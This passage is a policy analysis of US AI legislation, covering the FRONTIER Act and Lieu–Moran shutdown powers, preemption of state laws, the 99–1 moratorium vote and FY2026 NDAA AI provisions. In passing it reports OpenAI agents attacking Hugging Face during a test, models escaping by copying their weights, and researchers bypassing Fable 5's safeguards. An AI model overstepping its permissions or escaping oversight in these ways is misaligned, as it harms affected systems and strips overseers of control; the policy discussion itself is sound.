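The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. S. 2938 contains no such power, and the 2024 bill could only have blocked a release.

If the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, without warning, because a model seems about to help someone release a pathogen, the company has until March 11 to request a hearing. The secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, so the decision could come as late as April 10. The provisional order expires on April 15 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with new findings. The company can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but before one is issued, judges may hear only constitutional objections. A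 mistaken order could therefore keep a model offline for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied one could go to prison for up to 10 years. The threat of prison may matter more than the fine, which is well below the $37 million a day that Anthropic would lose by switching off a model that brought in a fifth of its revenue.

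The government had already improvised something like a shutdown in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies clearer protections but take away some of the president's freedom to act quickly.

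Lieu and Moran introduced a different shutdown bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. A year earlier, Moran, a Texas Republican, had asked witnesses where the red line for self-improving AI should be. Under the bill's two main provisions, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful models would have to build a way to shut them down, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including loss of control. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

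A company without a working mechanism could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million, double the FRONTIER Act's fine for a similar offense.

Lieu promised "clear authority and process" for shutdowns. A company can generally challenge a federal agency's final order in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a lawsuit can take months, and an official might have only hours to stop a runaway agent. If Congress enacted both bills, DHS could not use its new power against an imminent catastrophe unless the Lieu–Moran bill referred expressly to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

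Either kind of order works only if the company still controls every copy of the model. Neither would affect weights that a developer had published, thieves had stolen, or the model had copied to someone else's computers. Officials also have to find out about an escape in time, and under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, they might first hear of one three days after the company discovered it.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his own version that fall, which would leave control of the shutdown with the company. The company's engineers are likely to notice trouble first and can act without waiting for federal officials, and no official could use a shutdown to punish a company for political reasons. But Kennedy's approach is weakest when a company hesitates to turn off its best product, which is one of the situations a shutdown law should cover. A separate Senate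 draft relied on a duty of care, a general legal obligation to take reasonable precautions.

### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Federal safety rules can set a floor, which states may add to, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed. If Congress requires incident reports within 72 hours and Illinois requires them within 24, a company operating in Illinois has to meet the 24-hour deadline under a floor but can ignore it under a ceiling.

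The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits or reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of laws the bill would preempt. States would keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection and the use of AI by businesses and government. The preemption is narrower than in the June draft, but it is now permanent because the July version drops the three-year limit.

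Carson's strongest objection was about timing. Preemption would start the day the bill became law, but companies would have a year to publish safety plans. The department would have six months to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year after the first license to hire one. If officials used their full six months, no developer would have to hire a verifier until at least 18 months after the state laws stopped applying. The emergency powers would be available in the meantime, but officials would know less about when to use them.

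Carson also worried that courts would apply the clause to ordinary patient and consumer safety. His worry is reasonable, because the text's section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit them to catastrophes. If a state required makers of diagnostic AI to report errors that hurt patients, a company could argue that federal law overrides the requirement. The sponsors probably did not intend this and could fix it with a few words.

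ARI is also mostly right that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. An employee, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but this would not cover a report that the company was ignoring its safety plan. The sponsors had also dropped the whistleblower protections in the June draft.

Some safety advocates thought the bill was worth supporting anyway. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, but wanted changes. ARI proposed that the government assess companies itself until a private market for verifiers exists, and that Congress make preemption narrow and conditional.

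In September, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organizations sent Senate leaders a list of minimum demands, which included binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left states free to do more. Public Knowledge signed the letter despite having endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would set a ceiling on state rules. It may have seen the bill as an acceptable compromise and the letter as a statement of what it preferred.

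On November 19, Trahan moved toward their position. Her revisions would make the federal rules a minimum, reversing the July bill's treatment of state law, and would provide for independent evaluators and corrective orders. Corrective orders would give officials an option between a verifier's recommendation and an emergency shutdown. In the nerve agent example, officials could require a better filter without showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

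That same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports, and would establish civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to Jacobs' office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy emphasized "an outside set of eyes" and wanted Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

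Maloy's support is notable because the White House wanted a single, minimally burdensome national standard. But an outline commits its sponsors to less than a bill does. Beyer was still collecting advice on the text, and the three released the outline about six weeks before the 119th Congress was due to end.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | SAFE AI Act outline | Lieu–Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
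| Duty | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, audits and incident reports, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Safety plans, incident reports and outside checks | Build a shutdown mechanism and obey shutdown orders |
| Trigger | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for a safety plan | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with revenue and spending tests for heavier duties; imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order | Frontier models; serious and immediate danger for emergency action | Models and companies the cybersecurity agency selects; emergencies such as loss of control for an order |
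| Enforcer | Federal government and state attorneys general | Commerce Department, US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Federal government | DHS |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million a day or prison for defying an emergency order | Civil penalties | Up to $2 million a day for lacking a mechanism; up to $20 million for defying an order |
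| State law | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Permanently blocks developer rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further | No preemption reported |

Companies object to state-by-state rules because they train a frontier model once and sell it everywhere. OpenAI's June blueprint called for "reverse federalism," in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Trahan made a similar argument for the July bill, promising developers a "single, clear national standard," according to a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

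The burden of complying with several state laws is easy to exaggerate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering the same basic subjects: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If one state requires a report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can send both within 72 hours. Another form is a small expense for a developer that spends billions on AI. Audits could be a more serious problem, because if several states each required their own approved auditor, a company would have to open its most sensitive systems to several sets of outsiders, which would increase the risk of leaks.

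A floor is also open to a fair democratic objection. If the strictest state's rules shape how a company trains a model for the whole country, California's legislature is making decisions for people in Texas. Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has repeatedly failed to act. Carson described state lawmakers as a "backstop" during two decades of stalled federal technology legislation. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold supports the defenders' concern, because the ceiling could make it harder for states to cover models below that threshold.

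Congress could keep each state rule in force until the matching federal rule takes effect. California would keep collecting incident reports until the Commerce Department was ready to receive them, and companies would eventually have one national system. This would solve Carson's timing problem, but Congress would still be the only body able to strengthen the rules later.

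## The votes on blocking state AI laws

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Most of the 99 senators gave up very little by voting that way, so the margin is weak evidence of near-unanimous support in Congress for letting states regulate AI.

### A ban that some members had not noticed

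In May 2025 House Republicans put the moratorium into H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried most of Trump's tax and spending plans. With a few exceptions, it would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models." The section was about 450 words long, according to PolitiFact. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by one vote.

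Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill before discovering its AI section. "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security," she said at a June hearing covered by MeriTalk. *After muscling their bill through House, some Republicans have regrets* reported that Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, was similarly surprised by a provision on judges' contempt powers. The House vote is therefore almost no evidence of how many members wanted to block state AI laws. Greene promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium in it, and leaders had to take her threat seriously because they had a one-vote margin.

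House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the provision and pointed out that states could still enforce criminal laws and other laws that apply to everyone. So a state could have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to plan a poisoning, but it could not have required the chatbot's developer to test beforehand whether the chatbot could help plan one.

### The case for a single national rule

Johnson's main argument was national security. He told Caldwell (2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*) that "deep blue states" might stifle AI with regulation and weaken the US position against China. He said some of the analysis behind this was classified, so it is hard for outsiders to assess.

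Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made a more specific argument, reported in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. He said companies could manage the patchwork of state privacy laws because those laws shared many concepts, but he doubted that AI laws would share as many. Legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in six months, some of which dealt, in his words, with "fundamental national security questions." He said a patchwork of rules for frontier models would be "really damaging." His point is reasonable for catastrophic risk in particular, because federal agencies know far more than state legislatures about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers, and a model that can help with either endangers the whole country.

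Cruz also argued that left-wing groups wanted to use Democratic states' laws to "mandate woke AI." According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the pause, which was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

Congress has often replaced state rules with national ones. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article critical of the moratorium, cites food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. In those cases Congress wrote a federal standard, but it had none for AI. Even Obernolte had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing." When Johnson suggested that federal legislation would follow, Greene replied that she had not read that bill yet.

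Supporters also had trouble showing that state laws contradicted each other. Obsolete asked them for examples of AI rules that no company could obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, answered that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, which is inconvenient for companies but does not show that the rules contradict each other.

In a *New York Times* op-ed, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but opposed the moratorium, calling it "far too blunt an instrument." He wanted Congress to make leading developers disclose how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, according to The Verge's *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*. The arguments for a single rule support a proposal like his much more than they support ten years with no rule.

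### Cruz's condition on broadband money

Republicans were moving H.R. 1 through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Byrd Rule limits such bills to budget matters, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on what qualifies. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned on June 3 that he would use the rule against the ban because it had no effect on the federal budget.

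To solve this, Cruz made the ban a condition of federal funding. His first version would have applied to states receiving funds from a $42.5 billion federal program to expand internet access, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). On June 21 the parliamentarian ruled that a funding condition could stay. Days later she reopened the question, and the revised text applied only to states that accepted a share of a new $500 million. If such a state then enforced its AI laws, it could still put its share of the original $42.5 billion at risk.

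The Senate version was weaker than the House's ban because California could have kept its laws by refusing the money. Poorer states would have found that harder. Obsolete noted that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the original program, but Montana's share equaled 22% of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3%.

Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would be enough. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed a letter asking the majority leader, John Thune, to drop it. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Rick Scott of Florida had also expressed concerns.

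### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

Within days of that letter, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The text, printed in the Congressional Record for June 30, 2025, cut the pause to five years. It exempted generally applicable laws on subjects such as child online safety, child sexual abuse material and people's rights to their own name, voice and likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

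That proviso could have undone the exemptions. Tennessee, for example, has a law against imitating a singer's voice with AI. An AI company could have argued that the law burdened it more than anyone else and asked a court to stop the state from enforcing it. Cantwell said the amendment would do nothing to protect children or consumers. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* called the wording reasonable and warned that more specific exemptions would encourage other interests to demand their own. R Street is a free-market think tank, and one of its analysts, Adam Thierer, had proposed a moratorium in 2024.

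Blackburn had negotiated exemptions meant to protect children and musicians. A state law requiring AI developers to publish safety plans would not have qualified for an exemption, because it imposes a paperwork requirement specific to AI models.

The deal lasted about a day. On the night of June 30, Blackburn withdrew from it and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the whole section. Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, cosponsored the amendment, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement." Cruz blamed its collapse on outside interests, including China, California Governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader.

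Cruz then withdrew the compromise, acknowledging that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter," and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead. Early on July 1, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Trump signed H.R. 1 into law on July 4 without the moratorium.

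### The defense bill and the December order

In November, House Republican leaders considered putting a similar ban into the annual defense bill, and this time Trump publicly asked Congress for it. Hawley, Greene and Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders objected, according to a news report reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). About 80 House Democrats sent their own letter on November 26.

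Congress left the ban out of the defense bill. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules* names Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican senators who wanted states to keep their powers. Democrats also had more leverage than in June, because the defense bill, unlike H.R. 1, needed 60 votes in the Senate. Leaving the ban out did not require a separate roll call, so this second defeat does not appear in the voting record, though it probably took more work than winning the last 40 or so votes on July 1.

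Trump turned to an executive order. The House Democrats' letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025) described a reported draft that would create a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The order Trump signed on December 11 did both. It also directed his advisers to propose a federal law overriding state AI rules, with listed exceptions that included child safety but not catastrophic risk.

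Only Congress can override state laws wholesale, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal one. A state threatened with losing a grant can keep its law and go without the money.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Blackburn and the House Democrats who wrote in November both read too much into the result. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, by Blackburn, presented it as a rare case of "unanimous support." The House Democrats called it a clear, bipartisan message that Congress should not freeze state safeguards.

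The opposition was much smaller before Cruz conceded. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus would probably have voted to remove the moratorium, and Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, Collins, Cramer and Scott would have brought the total to 53. Fewer senators might have opposed the five-year version. If Blackburn had kept supporting it, and Cramer and Scott had accepted it, Cruz could have lost Hawley, Paul and Collins and still had 50 votes, with Vice President JD Vance to break the tie. Cruz said his deal "would have passed easily." It might well have passed, but probably by a narrow margin.

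After Cruz withdrew, the other Republicans could not save the moratorium by voting for it, and doing so would have put them on record against their own party's governors, 17 of whom had written to Congress opposing it. They had nothing to lose by voting against it. Senators often join the majority in this way on amendments that are certain to pass. Earlier that night, Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican, reminded colleagues that the Senate had once voted 100 to 0 for a proposal like her plan to deny unemployment benefits to millionaires, but the earlier proposal never became law.

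Some who voted yes also objected only to the timing of preemption. Blackburn, for example, said that Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed federal protections for children and privacy (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

The fight is still good evidence about the few Republicans who took a position while the outcome was in doubt. Hawley promised to do everything he could to kill the provision. Blackburn abandoned a deal that the president had praised, although Tennessee's large music industry also gave her a strong reason to do so. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium* (2025) attributed the result to this small rebellion, the Republicans' slim majority, and united Democratic opposition. That is a better explanation than that some 45 other Republicans suddenly changed their minds.

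### What the opponents were worried about

Most of the opposition had little to do with catastrophic risk. Markey's June 3 speech, which the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) misattributes to Jeff Merkley, was about weight-loss ads aimed at teenage girls, algorithms that deny medical care, and biased hiring tools. The closest he came to mentioning weapons was a general remark about AI "in the wrong hands." Cantwell's floor speech, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans' Big Beautiful Bill*, covered fraud, children, Chinese scams, and a Texas law on self-driving cars. On the night of the vote, Blackburn talked about children and the rights of entertainers, broadcasters, and authors.

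The Republican governors (2025) defended their states' laws on copyright, sexually explicit images and telling people when they are talking to an AI. They also considered it wrong for Congress to take away states' power to protect their citizens. Paul told Privacy Daily that he did not like the federal government "telling the states what to do on any issue." In a letter, 260 state lawmakers, almost evenly split between the parties, emphasized consumer transparency and protections for artists, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*.

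Greene was the clearest exception. She told Caldwell that even AI's creators "don't know if AI will kill us all," and wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet." After the Senate vote she said that "federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now." But she usually put states' rights first, and told Caldwell she would have "no part" in destroying them.

Hawley is harder to classify. In an interview with NOTUS, he objected to the moratorium, citing personal privacy and artists' work. Three months later he introduced S. 2938, which includes tests for loss of control. He may already have been worried about catastrophe and chosen arguments that would appeal to more Republicans, or he may have become worried over the summer.

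Opponents also had few catastrophic-risk laws to defend in June 2025. Newsom had vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, the year before, and New York's RAISE Act had passed the legislature but was not yet law. Many states already had laws in force on deepfakes and protecting children, and a senator could name the people they protected. By November California had enacted SB 53, and the House Democrats cited it as a sensible safety law for the largest AI companies, but they still gave more space to scams, bias, and chatbots linked to suicides. The attorneys general also concentrated on scams, deepfakes, and harm to children and older people, according to their national association, NAAG (2025).

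A member of Congress can oppose a ban on state AI laws and still oppose a particular state law. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker, signed the November letter that praised SB 53, but in 2024 she had opposed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to take precautions against catastrophe.

### No recorded vote on a catastrophic-risk bill

As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have held a recorded floor vote on any stand-alone bill about catastrophic AI risk, including the testing, safety-plan and shutdown bills and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

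Without such a vote, nobody can say with much confidence how many members would support binding safety rules. Cosponsor lists are the nearest substitute, but they show only who was willing to sign. Six senators introduced the whistleblower bill, which would require the least of companies. The other 94 may have supported it, opposed it or never looked at it.

The lack of a vote doesn't prove that a majority opposes these bills, either. Senate leaders may hold back a bill because it would fail, because it would pass and embarrass the president, or because it would take up days they want for something else. They also protect their members from awkward choices, as Cruz tried to do by suggesting a voice vote.

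The 99–1 vote doesn't fill this gap, because it left states free to act and required nothing of companies. Paul's reason for opposing the moratorium would, if anything, count against a mandatory federal testing program. A roll call on S. 2938 would distinguish senators like him from those who want the federal government to examine the models. It would also force Cruz's other Republican colleagues to choose while their votes could still change the result.

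## What the defense authorization acts put into law

While the stand-alone bills were pending, Congress wrote several requirements on advanced AI into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 had been enacted through the annual defense bill.

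Senior members of the House and Senate negotiated a common text from the two chambers' versions without a formal conference, and put it into S. 1071, an unrelated bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the House passed it 312–112 on December 10, 2025, and the Senate passed it 77–20 a week later. Trump signed it on December 18 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025).

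In the Congressional Record for December 16, Majority Leader John Thune called the act the product of a bipartisan process for the 65th year in a row. The wording of the AI sections is better evidence of interest than the vote totals, because someone had to draft it and persuade other negotiators to accept it.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535, which deals most directly with AGI, required the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Its members include the deputy heads of the military services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The defense secretary can add others from the department and from defense innovation centers.

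The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee six duties:

- Write a policy on how the Pentagon will evaluate, adopt and govern AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and reduce their risks.
- Forecast how current and emerging technologies could lead to AGI. These include frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing and new chip designs.
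- Assess where US adversaries are heading with AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
- Analyze how putting advanced AI into military networks could affect future commanders.
- Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI. It must cover human decision-making, people's ability to override AI, resources and measurable goals.
- Analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to defend against it.

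The law addresses loss of control only indirectly. The committee must consider whether people could override an AI system, which would matter if an agent that plans drone flights began giving orders its operators had not approved. But that duty concerns AI the Pentagon uses, and the duties on threats concern adversaries. Neither kind of duty would clearly apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a company's own test. The committee could discuss the attack in a forecast, but the law does not require it to work out how to prevent another.

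The phrase "more advanced than any existing" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the systems that existed in December 2025, the policy has to cover models that companies have released since. If it refers to the systems that exist at any given time, the committee only has to plan for the next generation.

The committee must meet at least once every three months and ends on December 31, 2027. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. That deadline falls four weeks after the end of the 119th Congress, which ordered the report.

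In *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) saw a risk that such a committee would become a box-checking exercise. The section provides no staff or budget, and the members already have demanding jobs. They might send subordinates who can draft an acceptable report but cannot settle a disagreement between the services. Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before reporting.

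### What changed in the negotiations

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced a stand-alone bill for the committee, *Senate Bill 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on July 31, 2025. It had the same chairs, members and three dates. According to ARI, which had lobbied for the idea, the final section combined Section 1626 of the Senate's defense bill with Section 235 of the House's.

Rounds had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. He defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks," and Kraus found the same definition in an earlier version of the defense bill. Negotiators removed AGI from the committee's name and dropped the definition, but kept the term in its list of duties.

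When the compromise appeared, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to use IBM's definition of AGI, which is matching or exceeding people at any task. This is much stricter than Rounds's definition. A system that did most office work better than people but could not run a laboratory experiment might be AGI under Rounds's bill but not under IBM's definition. The Pentagon is now free to choose either definition or a different one.

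In other respects the final text is more cautious than Rounds's bill, which was mostly about adopting AGI. He wanted a strategy with "ethical and policy guardrails," public-private partnerships, and new ways to pay for the technology, such as loan guarantees. The final section leaves out the financing ideas. It adds requests for a policy on reducing risk and an assessment of whether people could override AI, as well as a requirement for regular meetings. Some of this added language probably came from the House section, though negotiators may have written parts of it.

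Congress also dropped a measure on AI chips from the final law. The Senate's bill, according to LegiScan's *US SB2296*, included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. GovInfo's list of short titles in the enacted law does not include the GAIN AI Act. MeriTalk reported that Congress also left out the proposed ban on state AI laws.

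### Testing the Pentagon's own AI

Section 1533 creates a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The method must cover performance, testing, security, ethical principles, and documentation of how developers built a model. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department may use in the future. It can rely on assessments by other federal agencies, so CAISI's evaluations could become part of the process.

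According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the Pentagon had to create the team by June 1, 2026. The team has until June 1, 2027, to finish its method, and the defense secretary has until January 1, 2028, to assess every "major" AI system. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so by then the Pentagon will probably have replaced many of the models it used when Congress passed the law.

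A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or department functions, and it is connected to an important information system. A payroll assistant with 5,000 users could qualify if a breach would seriously harm employees, but a tool that helps 60 specialists plan cyberattacks would not, however capable it was. Basumallik and colleagues similarly noted that the most powerful systems might have very few users. The definition also excludes systems used only for research or testing.

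Like S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, Section 1533 does not prohibit the use of a system that performs poorly in testing. But the team must also develop a process for reviewing and approving uses of AI. If that process is strict, poor test results could prevent a model from being used for sensitive tasks.

The section's stated purpose includes both evaluating AI and enabling its "rapid development or procurement." ARI says it helped the section survive the final negotiations, which suggests that the section might have been cut. Section 6603 gives intelligence agencies the similar task of setting testing standards for their common uses of AI.

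### Waivers for autonomous weapons

A Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. For example, a commander might send a drone into an area, and the drone could then choose which vehicle to hit. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

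Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of granting a waiver. The unclassified notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. Section 1061 does not require another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to fix this.

Congress built up this section over several years. The fiscal 2024 defense act required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act added notice of individual waivers. None of these acts stops the Pentagon from using a particular weapon, but each makes it harder for the Pentagon to change how it handles autonomous weapons without Congress finding out.

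The deputy secretary, who grants the waivers, co-chairs the steering committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons. Both should understand the subject well, but they will be proposing guardrails for their own decisions.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Congress had already addressed the use of AI in nuclear weapons launches before 2025. In April 2023 Democrats Ed Markey, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck introduced a bill to prohibit federal spending on AI that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill did not become law, but section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act, signed in December 2024, made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The listed safeguards include checking that orders are genuine and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's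 decision to use nuclear weapons.

A positive human action means a person has to do something, such as turn a key. A system that launched missiles unless an officer canceled within five minutes would clearly violate the policy. But the policy offers less protection against bad advice. If an AI system gave commanders a false warning of incoming missiles, people could trust it, take every required step, and still start a nuclear war.

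Section 1638 is also only a statement of policy. It does not cut off funding for a forbidden system, as the 2023 bill would have done, or penalize building one. It still puts Congress on record in favor of a specific limit on AI, which Section 1535 does not do for AGI.

### What AI companies have to do

The 2026 act affects AI companies mostly as suppliers. It does not require AI companies in general to test their models, publish safety plans or report that a model has escaped.

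Section 1513, the furthest-reaching provision, requires the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it buys and apply them to its contractors. The standards must cover insider threats, theft, tampering, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and incident reporting. A developer that wanted to sell the Pentagon a frontier model might have to restrict which of its employees could copy the weights. The standards would not apply to developers without defense contracts. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against how much the standards would slow AI development, which gives companies an argument for lighter rules.

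Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance, through its AI Security Center, on preventing foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says this work includes identifying weaknesses in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain. The NSA knows how foreign spies break into networks, so its advice could be valuable. But companies can decline to follow the guidance, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain in their safety plans how they protect model weights.

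Section 6601 comes from the Intelligence Authorization Act, a yearly bill for the intelligence agencies, which negotiators included in the defense act. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* cites the House and Senate intelligence committees' reports on that bill.

| Section | What the government must do | Effect on AI companies |
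|---|---|---|
| 1535 | Plan for advanced AI and AGI, and report to Congress | No direct duty |
| 1533 | Develop a standard assessment and apply it to major Pentagon AI systems | Suppliers may have to document how they built and tested a model |
| 1061 | Notify Congress of autonomous weapons waivers | No direct duty |
| 1513 | Write security standards for AI purchases | Contractors will have to meet them |
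| 6601 | Develop guidance against theft and sabotage | Guidance only |
| 1532 | Keep DeepSeek's AI off Pentagon systems, with limited exceptions | DeepSeek loses the Pentagon as a possible customer |

The firmest restriction on any developer in this group applies to a Chinese company. In the hearings, members also agreed more easily on limits for China than for American companies.

### Few public signs of progress

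Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 to brief Senate staff within 60 days on plans for the steering committee. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent." As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. There still appeared to be no such material in early December.

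This is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee or its meetings. A late or thin report in January would be much stronger evidence. The Section 1533 team is also hard to follow from outside, because the Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of creating it but does not have to publish the briefing.

In November the Pentagon changed the name of the office responsible for that team from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The Pentagon said the office's mission would stay the same, so the new name is not evidence of new work on superintelligence.

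Staffing may be a bigger problem. The office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The steering committee and the assessment team will need people with the same skills, though the finding does not show that either is failing.

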